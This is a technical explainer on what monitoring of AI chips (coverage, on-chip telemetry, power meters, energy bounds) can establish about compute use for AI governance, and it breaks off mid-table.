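# What Monitoring of AI Chips Can and Cannot Show About Their Use

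## What a monitoring system covers and what it leaves out

AI chips are processors designed for the repetitive arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and connect them into clusters so that many chips can share one job. Training means building a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can also simulate weather or molecules.

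Governments are interested in AI chips because the amount of computation used to train a model roughly indicates what it can do, and because large amounts of computation need equipment that somebody can find and count. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK as of April 2026.

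In an independent check, a verifier tries to establish from outside how an operator used the chips it runs. The verifier may be a national regulator, a treaty partner or an international inspectorate. Many papers call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. The operator usually starts by declaring its sites, its chips and its workloads, meaning the jobs it ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to check that declared activity is what the operator claims and complies with the rules. The second is to check that no undeclared activity took place, on either declared or undeclared chips.

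If the verifier goes through a month of records and finds no large training run, it can conclude only that it recognised no such run in those records. To draw any conclusion about the operator's overall conduct, it also needs to know how much computation could have run unrecorded and how likely it was to recognise a training run in the records.

### The observation boundary

An observation boundary is the stated limit on the devices, network paths and times that a monitoring system covers. A usable description might be "the power draw of the 9,000 GPUs in halls A to C, and the traffic on the building's two external fibre links, from 1 to 27 June". Leaving out any of these details makes the records look more complete than they are.

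Cloud companies already keep billing records of which customer used which chips and for how long, but Ansari notes that each company's records cover only its own machines. They omit chips that a firm runs on its own premises, and they do not add up one customer's use across several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) addresses this last gap when it discusses audits that would cap how much computation a cloud company may supply to certain customers. Because a customer could split its work among providers, the paper proposes a platform on which providers share information.

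Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so what a verifier can learn about the training depends on where they record network traffic. A verifier who records at a data centre's outer connection learns about exchanges with other sites but not about those between two racks in the same room. A device on the cable between those racks records their exchanges but misses the data centre's traffic with other sites.

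Time is the easiest of the three to overlook. A logger may start a week late or stop for maintenance. A meter that takes one reading an hour leaves about fifty-nine minutes unrecorded. A training run can also begin before the monitoring period starts and finish after it ends.

Coverage is the share of a named total that lies inside the boundary, so a coverage percentage means little unless the total is stated. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and the verifier monitors 9,000 of them for 27 days out of 30. The verifier can truthfully report that it covered 90% of the chips. It can also report 81% of device-hours (a device-hour is one chip available for one hour), because it covered 90% of the chips for 90% of the time. The share of chips with a complete month of records is zero. If the operator also owns 5,000 identical chips that it never declared, coverage of all its device-hours is only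 54%, but the verifier's records would be the same.

That last case is the worst, because the verifier cannot calculate the true figure from its own records. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says that the value of checks on chip use depends on how much of the total stock of relevant chips the system covers, and warns that such checks cannot rule out work in secret data centres. Finding those sites requires other methods.

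### How much coverage a claim needs

A verifier may want to establish that something happened, that no more than a given amount of it happened, or that it did not happen at all. These claims require very different coverage, and much confusion in this field comes from using evidence for one to support another.

One sound record can be enough to show that something happened. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI companies must run the model they claim to run, rather than a cheaper one. The verifier has to confirm that a company's declaration of its work is accurate, but does not need to search for hidden chips, because work run elsewhere could not make the declaration false.

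To set an upper limit on use, the verifier must also know the operator's total capacity, subtract the part that verified records account for, and treat the remainder as possibly used. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a procedure of this sort, called compute accounting, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The data centre's operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the register, and the operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step non-trivial for most ways of classifying workloads. The method can work even when the verified records cover a fairly small share of capacity, provided that the remainder is small in absolute terms.

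The evidence a verifier needs also depends on what the rule limits. Baker and colleagues point out that records of use are irrelevant if a rule caps how many chips an operator may own. The verifier then needs declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters.

The claim that nothing happened is the hardest to establish, because any unobserved chip could have run some small job. In practice the claim has to be that nothing above a certain size happened, and the size chosen determines whether verifying this is feasible. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Even at that scale, a modest violation on declared chips and another on undeclared chips can add up to a large one, so they say each check should use a lower threshold,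 perhaps half the overall one.

Rules on research would need far finer resolution. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites, examined the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. A single H100 running at its peak rate can perform 10²¹ FLOP in under twelve days. To rule out an experiment of that size on 10,000 chips over a month, the verifier would have to observe all but about twelve of the 300,000 device-days, or 99.996% of them.

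### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Unobserved capacity is the most computation that could have run outside the observation boundary. For the operator with 10,000 H100s it is easy to work out. The chips offer 300,000 device-days in the month, and the verifier monitors 9,000 × 27 = 243,000 of them. The other 57,000 consist of 30,000 device-days on the thousand chips that nobody monitored and 27,000 from the three missing days on the rest. A day has 86,400 seconds, and an H100's published peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10¹² operations) per second. So:

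57,000 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about half the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If every assumption behind the figure holds, the verifier can conclude that a complete training run at the threshold could not have fit in the gap, but it cannot rule out a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Real jobs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same gap. Baker and colleagues report that training already commonly reaches about 50%, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁴. These figures are estimates for a typical operator, and a more efficient one would exceed them. A verifier who needs an upper bound should therefore use the peak, or at least a utilisation that no operator could plausibly exceed.

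| Assumption about the 57,000 device-days | Most computation they could hold |
|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 16-bit, full peak rate | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, 50% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, 40% utilisation | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100 PCIe, 16-bit, full peak rate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit, full peak rate | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The rows differ mainly because a chip's peak rate depends on its version and on how it stores numbers. NVIDIA sells the H100 as an SXM module and as a slower PCIe card. Its datasheet gives 16-bit rates of 1,979 teraFLOP per second for the SXM module and 1,513 for the PCIe card, twice the figures used for the table. The datasheet rates assume sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zeros in the model and, according to NVIDIA's technical description, doubles the standard rate. Because the doubled rate counts the skipped multiplications,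 the undoubled ("dense") figure is the better measure of work done.

The ceiling depends on the number format, however. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and 8-bit arithmetic raises the ceiling almost to the EU threshold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists rates for NVIDIA's older A100 of 19.5 trillion operations per second in one 32-bit format, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. A verifier who does not know which format ran in the gap has to allow for the fastest. Device-hours are also a poor total for a mixed fleet, because at 16 bits an A100 can do less than a third as much computation in an hour as an H100.

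The result depends just as much on other assumptions. The calculation assumes that there are only 10,000 chips. It also assumes that the published peak is accurate, although Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known reference chips in case the manufacturer is colluding with the operator. Finally, it assumes that the verifier correctly identified all the work done in the monitored 81%. If the verifier mistook part of a training run for something else during those 243,000 device-days, the compute used for that part must be added to the 4.9 × 10²⁴.

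Unobserved capacity also adds up across months. If the same gap recurs every month, the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP just after the end of the second month at the peak rate, or during the sixth month at 40% utilisation. A series of monthly reports can therefore leave room for a threshold run even if each report is correct that the gap in its own month is too small for one.

The ceiling does not reflect when the missing device-days occur. If all 9,000 monitored chips go unobserved on the same three days, the operator has 10,000 unobserved chips on those days and 1,000 for the rest of the month. If the outages are evenly staggered, it has about 1,900 at any moment. Network records might lower the ceiling by showing that the unobserved chips lacked the fast connections that training needs. Relying heavily on this would be risky, because Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training, in which separate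 sites work on one model, to let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together.

### Momentary readings and running totals

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes how much computation a customer has done over a period from how much computing power the customer has available at a given moment. Thresholds on training runs apply to the computation done, while caps on supply apply to the computing power available. Records of one are weak evidence of the other.

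Consider one H100 that works at its peak rate for six hours and sits idle for the other eighteen hours of the day. A snapshot, meaning a single reading, gives either 100% activity or none, depending on the hour. A daily average gives 25%, and so would a chip that worked at quarter speed all day. A cumulative counter, which works like the odometer in a car, goes up by about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. A continuous record shows when the work started and stopped. ("Continuous" is a loose word here. Digital records consist of separate readings, and what matters is that the interval between them is much shorter than any activity of interest.)

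A counter is especially useful for setting upper limits because it keeps counting when nobody reads it. Suppose the 9,000 monitored chips had reliable counters that ran through the three missing days. The verifier could subtract the reading before the gap from the reading after it to find how much computation took place in between, though not what kind. Only the 30,000 device-days on the 1,000 unmonitored chips would then remain unmeasured, and those chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Billing records can substitute for a counter if the verifier multiplies the accelerator-hours billed by an assumed utilisation, but the accuracy of the result depends on that assumption.

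Snapshots have the opposite weakness, since a short activity can fall between two of them. If the verifier takes instantaneous readings at a regular interval D, and an activity lasts for a time L, the chance that at least one reading falls within the activity is

min(1, L/D).

When an activity's length, L, is less than the interval between readings, D, at most one reading can fall within the activity, and only if the activity begins less than L before the next reading is due. If the starting time is unrelated to the timetable (a "random phase"), the wait for the next reading is equally likely to be anything from zero to D, so the chance that a reading falls within the activity is L/D. With one reading a day, a six-hour job has a 25% chance of coinciding with a reading. When L is at least D, some reading must fall within the activity.

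Random phase is a strong assumption. An operator who knows the timetable can choose when to start a job, and if the job is shorter than D, the chance may fall to zero. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier either take periodic readings so often that an operator could not practically slow its chips down before each one, or take enough readings at random moments.

A reading taken during a violation may not reveal it. A meter might record a high power draw in the middle of a training run, but Ansari observes that power alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. If the verifier has a chance q of recognising a violation from one reading taken during it, the detection probability for a job shorter than D is q × L/D. With q at one half, the six-hour job's 25% becomes 12.5%. Longer jobs produce more readings, but these are not independent chances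 of detection, because a training run that resembles inference at noon probably still resembles it at one o'clock. The verifier can raise q by treating more patterns as suspicious, but this also raises the false alarm rate, the share of permitted activity that is wrongly flagged.

### What the missing records could contain

To reason about gaps like these, economists first ask which values of the unknown quantity fit both the data and the assumptions. They call all such values together the identified set. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a quantity as partially identified when this set is smaller than the full range of logically possible values but larger than a single point.

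Suppose the verifier finds that training took up 10% of the 243,000 device-days it monitored, which is 8.1% of all 300,000. The missing 19% could have been all training or none, so the true share is between 8.1% and 27.1%. The width of this range equals the share of the data that is missing. Manski shows that this holds for proportions in general when one assumes nothing about the missing data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such limits worst-case bounds.

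If the verifier found no training at all, as when a regulator sees no large training run in its records, the range runs from zero to 19%. Another month of monitoring with the same gaps would leave the range 19 percentage points wide, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but adds no information about the part of the operation that the records always leave out.

Assuming that the unseen part resembles the part on record would turn the range into a single figure, 10% in the first case and zero in the second. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. He sees broad agreement on it only in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides which outcomes the researcher observes.

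If the verifier chooses at random which chips or hours to examine, and the operator can neither predict nor influence the choice, the unexamined chips and hours should resemble the examined ones, apart from sampling error. This assumption fails when the operator decides which hall to leave out of the agreement or when to schedule maintenance, because it may have based that decision on what would go unexamined. Even with an honest operator, loggers that break down in overheated racks would miss the busiest hours.

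A verifier can make assumptions that fall between assuming nothing and assuming that the gap is harmless. Suppose trustworthy electricity records show that the 9,000 monitored chips had no power on one of their three missing days. That removes 9,000 device-days from the gap, narrows the range from 19 percentage points to 16, and lowers the ceiling on hidden computation to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain depends entirely on the electricity records. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A verifier who reports both the range and the assumption lets a sceptical treaty partner see how the answer changes without the assumption. Kimpson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power measurements, where the missing information is how much computation the chips performed per unit of energy.

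## Activity counters built into the chips

Recent NVIDIA GPUs constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and activity. Software can read these measurements, called telemetry, through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings alone can distinguish AI training from everything else a chip might be doing. Their results give a measured value for q, the chance of recognising a violation from readings taken during it, which the earlier example assumed to be one half.

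Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the chip, whereas another method cited by Rahman and Tajdari, based on a detailed profiling tool, makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The readings also contain no code, training data or model weights, so an operator has less reason to refuse access.

### The nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, two of which measure how busy the chip is. NVIDIA defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of a sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU, and memory utilisation as the percentage during which the chip was reading or writing its main memory. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

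A program that keeps only a small part of the chip busy can therefore produce the same 100% reading as one that uses the whole chip. The earlier calculation of unobserved capacity used a different measure of utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and a verifier who confuses the two will miscalculate the FLOP.

A third counter gives the amount of memory in use. Training usually fills memory in its first seconds and then holds it at a steady level. Two more counters measure power draw and temperature, and temperature follows power with a delay. Two clock readings give the speeds of the processing units and the memory. The last two counters measure data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and its host computer. None of the nine measures traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so they can show that several chips are training together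 only through the effects of joint training on the other readings.

This record will lack utilisation figures for some chips inside the observation boundary. NVIDIA lets an owner partition one GPU among several users, and its documentation lists utilisation as unavailable on GPUs partitioned this way.

### How the classifier works

The classifier judges a window of time, usually 30 seconds, which gives 30 readings from each counter. From these 270 numbers it computes 166 features. Most of them (117) are simple statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the spread, thirteen for each counter. Another fifteen are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series resembles itself after a delay of k seconds:

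r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t and x̄ is the window's mean. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, r(10) is high. Rahman and Tajdari compute r for GPU utilisation, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The remaining 34 features include the ratio of power to utilisation, the share of time spent idle and the rate at which memory fills up.

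Patterns in the counter readings over time help identify training because training repeats the same steps. The chip runs a batch of data forward through the model, works backward to find how each of the model's internal numbers should change, then updates the model and starts again. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. The level of a reading alone is less informative. Rahman and Tajdari found that, on one version of the H100, 101 of 286 setups that involved no training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

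A random forest then uses the features to estimate the probability that a window contains training. It combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which classifies the window through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the probability at which a window is flagged.

### What the tests found

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other kinds, including scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling. Rahman and Tajdari report 162 distinct workloads, but their categories add up to 149 in one place and 152 in another. The runs averaged about five minutes of chip time, and none used more than eight GPUs.

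The runs were split into five groups, and the classifier was fitted to four and tested on the fifth, with each group serving once as the test. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run used to fit it. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. Recall, the share of training windows that it flagged, was 98.9%, and the false alarm rate was 3.06%. Shortening the window from 30 seconds to 5 lowered accuracy only from 98.21% to 98.15%, a much smaller difference than the variation among the five test groups.

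The classifier's accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds missing from its training data. In April 2026, Ansari had reported 95% accuracy for earlier classifiers in cooperative settings and noted that no one had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

A verifier will also encounter chips released after it built its classifier. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on one GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90% if both were data-centre models. It often fell below 50%, worse than chance, when they trained on a consumer model and tested on a data-centre one. Training on more GPU models largely removed the problem. When they held out each of nine models in turn and trained on the other eight, the classifier scored 100% on eight of the held-out models and 99.8% on the B200, according to their table (their text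 says 99.4%).

These last figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, both because they are for undisguised work and because many of the jobs on the ninth chip would also have been in the training data from the other eight. When Rahman and Tajdari left one undisguised workload at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. They did not test AMD or Huawei chips, or the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those chips have different counters, so somebody would have to collect new data from them.

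### How often a flag is right

Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 windows, of which 1% contain training. The classifier flags about 99 of the 100 training windows. It also flags about 303 (3.06%) of the other 9,900. About a quarter of the 402 flags are therefore correct.

In general, if p is the share of windows that contain training, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

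When p, the share of windows that are training, is 10%, 78% of flags are right, but when p is 0.1%, only 3% are. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of flags were right because, as the formula implies, training made up a little over half of their windows. That share might be realistic for a laboratory's research cluster, but a verifier should expect a far lower one in a data centre that claims to run only inference.

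The number of false flags also grows with the fleet. If a new 30-second window starts every 15 seconds, as in Rahman and Tajdari's test, each chip produces 5,760 windows a day. If the chips never train anything, each would trigger about 176 false flags a day, and the 9,000 monitored chips in the running example would together trigger about 1.6 million. A verifier can require a higher probability before flagging a window, which Rahman and Tajdari note doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it would then miss more training. For 90% of flags to be correct when p is 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11% with recall unchanged.

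An unflagged window is much stronger evidence than a flagged one, because only about one of the 9,598 windows that the classifier leaves unflagged in the example contains training. The method is therefore better suited to ruling out training than to showing that it took place, as long as the work resembles what Rahman and Tajdari tested and nobody has disguised it.

A correct flag shows only that one chip was training something for half a minute, which may not be enough to show a violation. If the rule bans all training at a site, the flag may justify an inspection. Under a rule like the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, most training falls below the threshold, and the verifier needs evidence beyond the classifier's flags to work out which chips were training the same model and how much computation they did together.

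### Why neighbouring windows are not separate evidence

A second flag in a row would make a false alarm less likely if errors in different windows were independent. The chance of two consecutive false alarms would then be 0.0306², or about one in 1,070, and the chance of three would be about one in 35,000.

However, neighbouring windows are not independent. A 30-second window that starts 15 seconds after the start of the previous one shares half its readings with it. Leaving a gap between windows would remove the overlap, but the same job would usually still be running and look the same, as already noted for repeated meter readings.

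Most errors more likely come from certain jobs that persistently resemble the wrong category than from random noise in the readings. Lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 30 provided six times as many readings, which should have considerably reduced errors caused by noise, but it barely helped.

This also affects how much confidence to place in the 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari had 26,496 windows, but they came from 1,396 runs, or about 19 per run. Statisticians adjust for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

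n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of windows, m the number per run, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same run. If ρ were 0.5, the windows would be worth about 2,650 independent ones. If ρ were 1, so that each run was either all right or all wrong, they would be worth only 1,396. Many of those runs, moreover, were repeats of the same workload. The false alarm rate really rests on fewer than 60 kinds of permitted work, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that these leave out common ones, such as inference systems that serve many users at once. A data centre full of such systems could have a false alarm rate well above or below 3%.

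The classifier's misses also cluster. When it misreads a training run, it may do so from beginning to end, and the verifier then records the whole run as permitted work. If misses fell at random, the training that the verifier missed would amount to about 1.1% of the training it caught, which would hardly change the estimate of unobserved capacity.

A verifier should therefore count flagged jobs instead of flagged windows. To confirm a flag, it needs evidence such as the operator's job records or readings from a power meter outside the chip, because their errors have a different cause.

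### The gap inside a power reading

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that a power reading on some chips covers much less time than the second in which it is taken. They tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by running a program that switched between high and low power at controlled intervals. For the chips they physically had, they also compared the built-in readings with those of an external meter that took 5,000 measurements a second.

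An A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages the power drawn during only 25 of those milliseconds and omits the other 75. In one demonstration, readings for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program fell within the measured 25 milliseconds.

| Chip and type of reading | New value every | Time covered by each value |
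|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1 second |
| GH200, GPU activity | 100 ms | 20 ms |

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that A100s and H100s sample only 25% of the running time. In their detailed results, however, the 25% figure for the H100 applies only to the "instant" reading, while the default reading is an average over one second. They describe that average as a running average of the instant reading. If the chip computes it that way, the average still misses the time that the instant reading doesn't sample.

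The driver version can also change the power reading. On the RTX 3090 and similar chips, the default reading was an average over one second in older drivers, over 100 milliseconds in driver version 530, and over one second again in later versions. A verifier who compares power records from different months needs to know which driver was running.

The gap is even larger on an A100 when a monitor takes one reading a second. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the one-second average does not apply to the A100's chip, so each reading covers only 25 milliseconds out of 1,000, or 2.5% of the time. Thousands of these brief samples still give a fair enough picture to recognise a long job, and Rahman and Tajdari classified undisguised work on their A100s without error. The gap matters much more for measuring energy. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the readings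 without correction, the error in energy averaged 39%.

Yang and colleagues reduced the average error to about 5% by running each program many times, inserting short delays and discarding the first readings. A verifier cannot use this method on a month-long training run, because the operator would have to repeat the run 32 times. The remaining 5% comes mostly from small differences between electrical components. NVIDIA's documentation had put the error at 5 watts, but 5% of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts. These errors may partly cancel across thousands of chips, though Yang and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

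Their study predates 2025 and stops at the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and GH200, so it does not cover Blackwell chips. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA GPUs still update their power readings only about ten times a second, even with the instant option that driver 530 introduced. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes related problems on AMD chips, whose power readings arrive late and smooth out short spikes.

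Researchers now often avoid the problem by reading a counter that keeps a running total of the energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses NVIDIA's energy counter as its main measure because one-second averages are too coarse to measure short phases of work. The AMD study similarly calculates power by dividing the change in the energy counter by the time elapsed.

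NVIDIA also provides running totals of activity on Hopper and later chips. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, collected these totals for four weeks from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Because the chip adds up activity continuously, the difference between two readings a minute apart includes every spike in between. Utilisation calculated from these totals correlated more strongly with power use (0.86) than the ordinary utilisation reading did (0.79).

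These counters close the gap in time, but their figures can still be inaccurate. In tests with three applications, Wassermann and colleagues found that one measure of how busy the processing units were differed from a detailed profiler's result by an average of 28 percentage points, until they corrected for changes in clock speed. The energy counter's running total also depends on the chip's sensor, so a verifier would want to check the counter against an external meter on each type of chip before using it to set an upper limit.

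### Whether the readings are genuine and complete

All of these error rates depend on the chip's readings reaching the verifier unaltered. That is plausible when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer controls only its own programs and the company can read the counters without the customer's help. But an operator under outside inspection controls the driver and all other software on the machine, so it could send the verifier invented numbers.

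To prevent this, according to Rahman and Tajdari, each counter reading needs a protected path out of the chip, a signature made with a key held in the hardware, and protection against being replayed later. The monitoring software must also prove that it is the approved version through attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity. Rahman and Tajdari assumed these protections and did not build them.

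Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Ansari's survey found no working prototype of the alternative, a purpose-built meter inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained such protections.

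Signatures establish where readings came from, but not that all of them arrived. A verifier can number the readings to make gaps obvious, but the classifier cannot label windows it never received. In the running example, even a perfect classifier would not reduce the 57,000 unmonitored device-days or the 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that could be performed in them. The 5,000 undeclared chips that the operator might own would send no readings.

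## A power meter outside the chip

An operator that controls a machine's software can send a verifier invented readings, but a sensor clamped around the machine's power cable doesn't depend on that software. The verifier can own the sensor, seal it against tampering and read it without the operator's help. The operator still influences the sensor's readings by choosing what runs on the chips, but it can't substitute invented ones.

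Power records can help show what kind of work a chip ran and how much of it. Moment-to-moment changes in power are evidence of the kind of work, and total energy is evidence of the amount, since every operation uses a little. Researchers tested both in 2026. An outside sensor identified the kind of work with 97% accuracy, but total energy set only a very loose limit on the amount.

### Recognising training from a power cable

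For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, so each five-second recording contained about 50 million. The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used would supply a total of 45 readings in that time.

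Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings. Of these, 680 came from seventeen openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times in each of three styles of training. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI activities, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

The classifier uses one random forest to detect whether a recording contains AI work and, if it does, a second to label the work as training or inference. They use 30 features, most of which describe the mix of fast and slow fluctuations in the current. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on language models left out of its training data, it classified 97% of recordings correctly. Labeling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

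Training stands out mainly because of its last step, updating the model. The forward and backward steps keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but the update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current drops briefly. Inference has no update step. Nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, which suggests that a much cheaper sensor would work.

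The 97% was measured in a laboratory, where several features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be in a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a large training run with longer steps could contain no update. Their inference jobs processed prompts without generating any text, and generating text is a large part of what a commercial chatbot does. They also used only one H200, so nobody yet knows how well the classifier would work on another H200, let alone on a different type of chip.

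They also made 680 recordings of training they had tried to disguise, using four methods that slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases they report. Their improved classifier was built with examples of three methods and tested on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the methods, but only 48–88% under the hardest one, depending on the language model. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the hardest method to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule for this disguise, and a verifier would have no such rule for a disguise that nobody had anticipated.

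A verifier would need to install one of these probes on every chip inside the operator's servers, which means 9,000 probes in the running example. Operators may also object because a fast power record could expose trade secrets that one reading a second would not. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used such physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

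### From watts to operations

If every operation uses energy, a verifier might hope to read the total energy and work back to the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues examined how far this is possible in the November 2026 version of their paper on power draw. They start from

P = rF + P₀.

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power used by everything except arithmetic, such as fans and idle circuits. If r and P₀ were fixed and known, the verifier could calculate F by subtracting P₀ from the meter reading and dividing by r.

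r varies a great deal. A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch. Longer number formats involve more transistors, and some data makes more of them switch. Fetching data from more distant memory also takes more energy, as does running at a higher voltage. A faster clock doesn't change r directly, because it raises power and operations in the same proportion, but it usually requires a higher voltage.

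Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory arrangement. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, the data by a factor of 1.88 and the memory arrangement by a factor of 1.04. They had no permission to set the clock on the computer they used, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 for voltage, based on published figures.

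Knowing the number format removes most, but not all, of this variation. With 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An A100 that spends 219 watts on arithmetic could therefore be performing anywhere from 100 trillion to 199 trillion operations a second with the same meter reading.

The totals consistent with the reading form an identified set. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, so the set is an interval from the declared number of operations to that number plus the most undeclared work that could have gone undetected. A power meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, so the verifier has to establish that in some other way, for instance by re-running it. They also assume a perfect meter. This assumption matters less than it might seem, because random measurement error averages out over a long period, while uncertainty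 about r does not.

### Two limits on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues use β for their upper bound on the interval's width, expressed as a share of M, the number of operations the machine could perform in the whole period at its peak rate in the declared number format. For one A100 working for a day in 16-bit numbers, M is about 2.7 × 10¹⁹. A β of 0.5 would mean that undeclared work equal to half a day at full speed could have gone unnoticed.

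The energy reading sets one limit. Let D be the number of declared operations and U the number of undeclared ones, let c be the energy per undeclared operation, and let E₀ be the overhead energy. The total is then

E = rD + cU + E₀.

The verifier doesn't know r or E₀, only the range in which each lies. It therefore has to accept any total that honest work could have reached, up to

E ≤ rₘₐₓD + Eₘₐₓ,

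where rₘₐₓ is the highest plausible cost of a declared operation and Eₘₐₓ the highest plausible overhead. Now suppose that the declared work in fact used the least energy possible (rₘᵢₙ) and that the overhead was also at its lowest (Eₘᵢₙ). The difference between what the verifier must accept and what the declared work used is available for undeclared work:

U ≤ [(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)D + (Eₘₐₓ − Eₘᵢₙ)] / c.

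Setting c to its lowest plausible value gives the largest possible U. Dividing both sides by M then gives U/M ≤ sh + b, where h = D/M is the declared utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work took up. The limit rises with h because declaring more work adds uncertainty about how much energy that work used.

The machine's spare time sets the other limit. Declared work that uses a share h of the capacity must take at least a share h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h for anything else. If undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it can amount to at most (1 − h)γ.

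Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the lower one applies:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared work as a share of the machine's capacity | Between 0 and 1, chosen by the operator |
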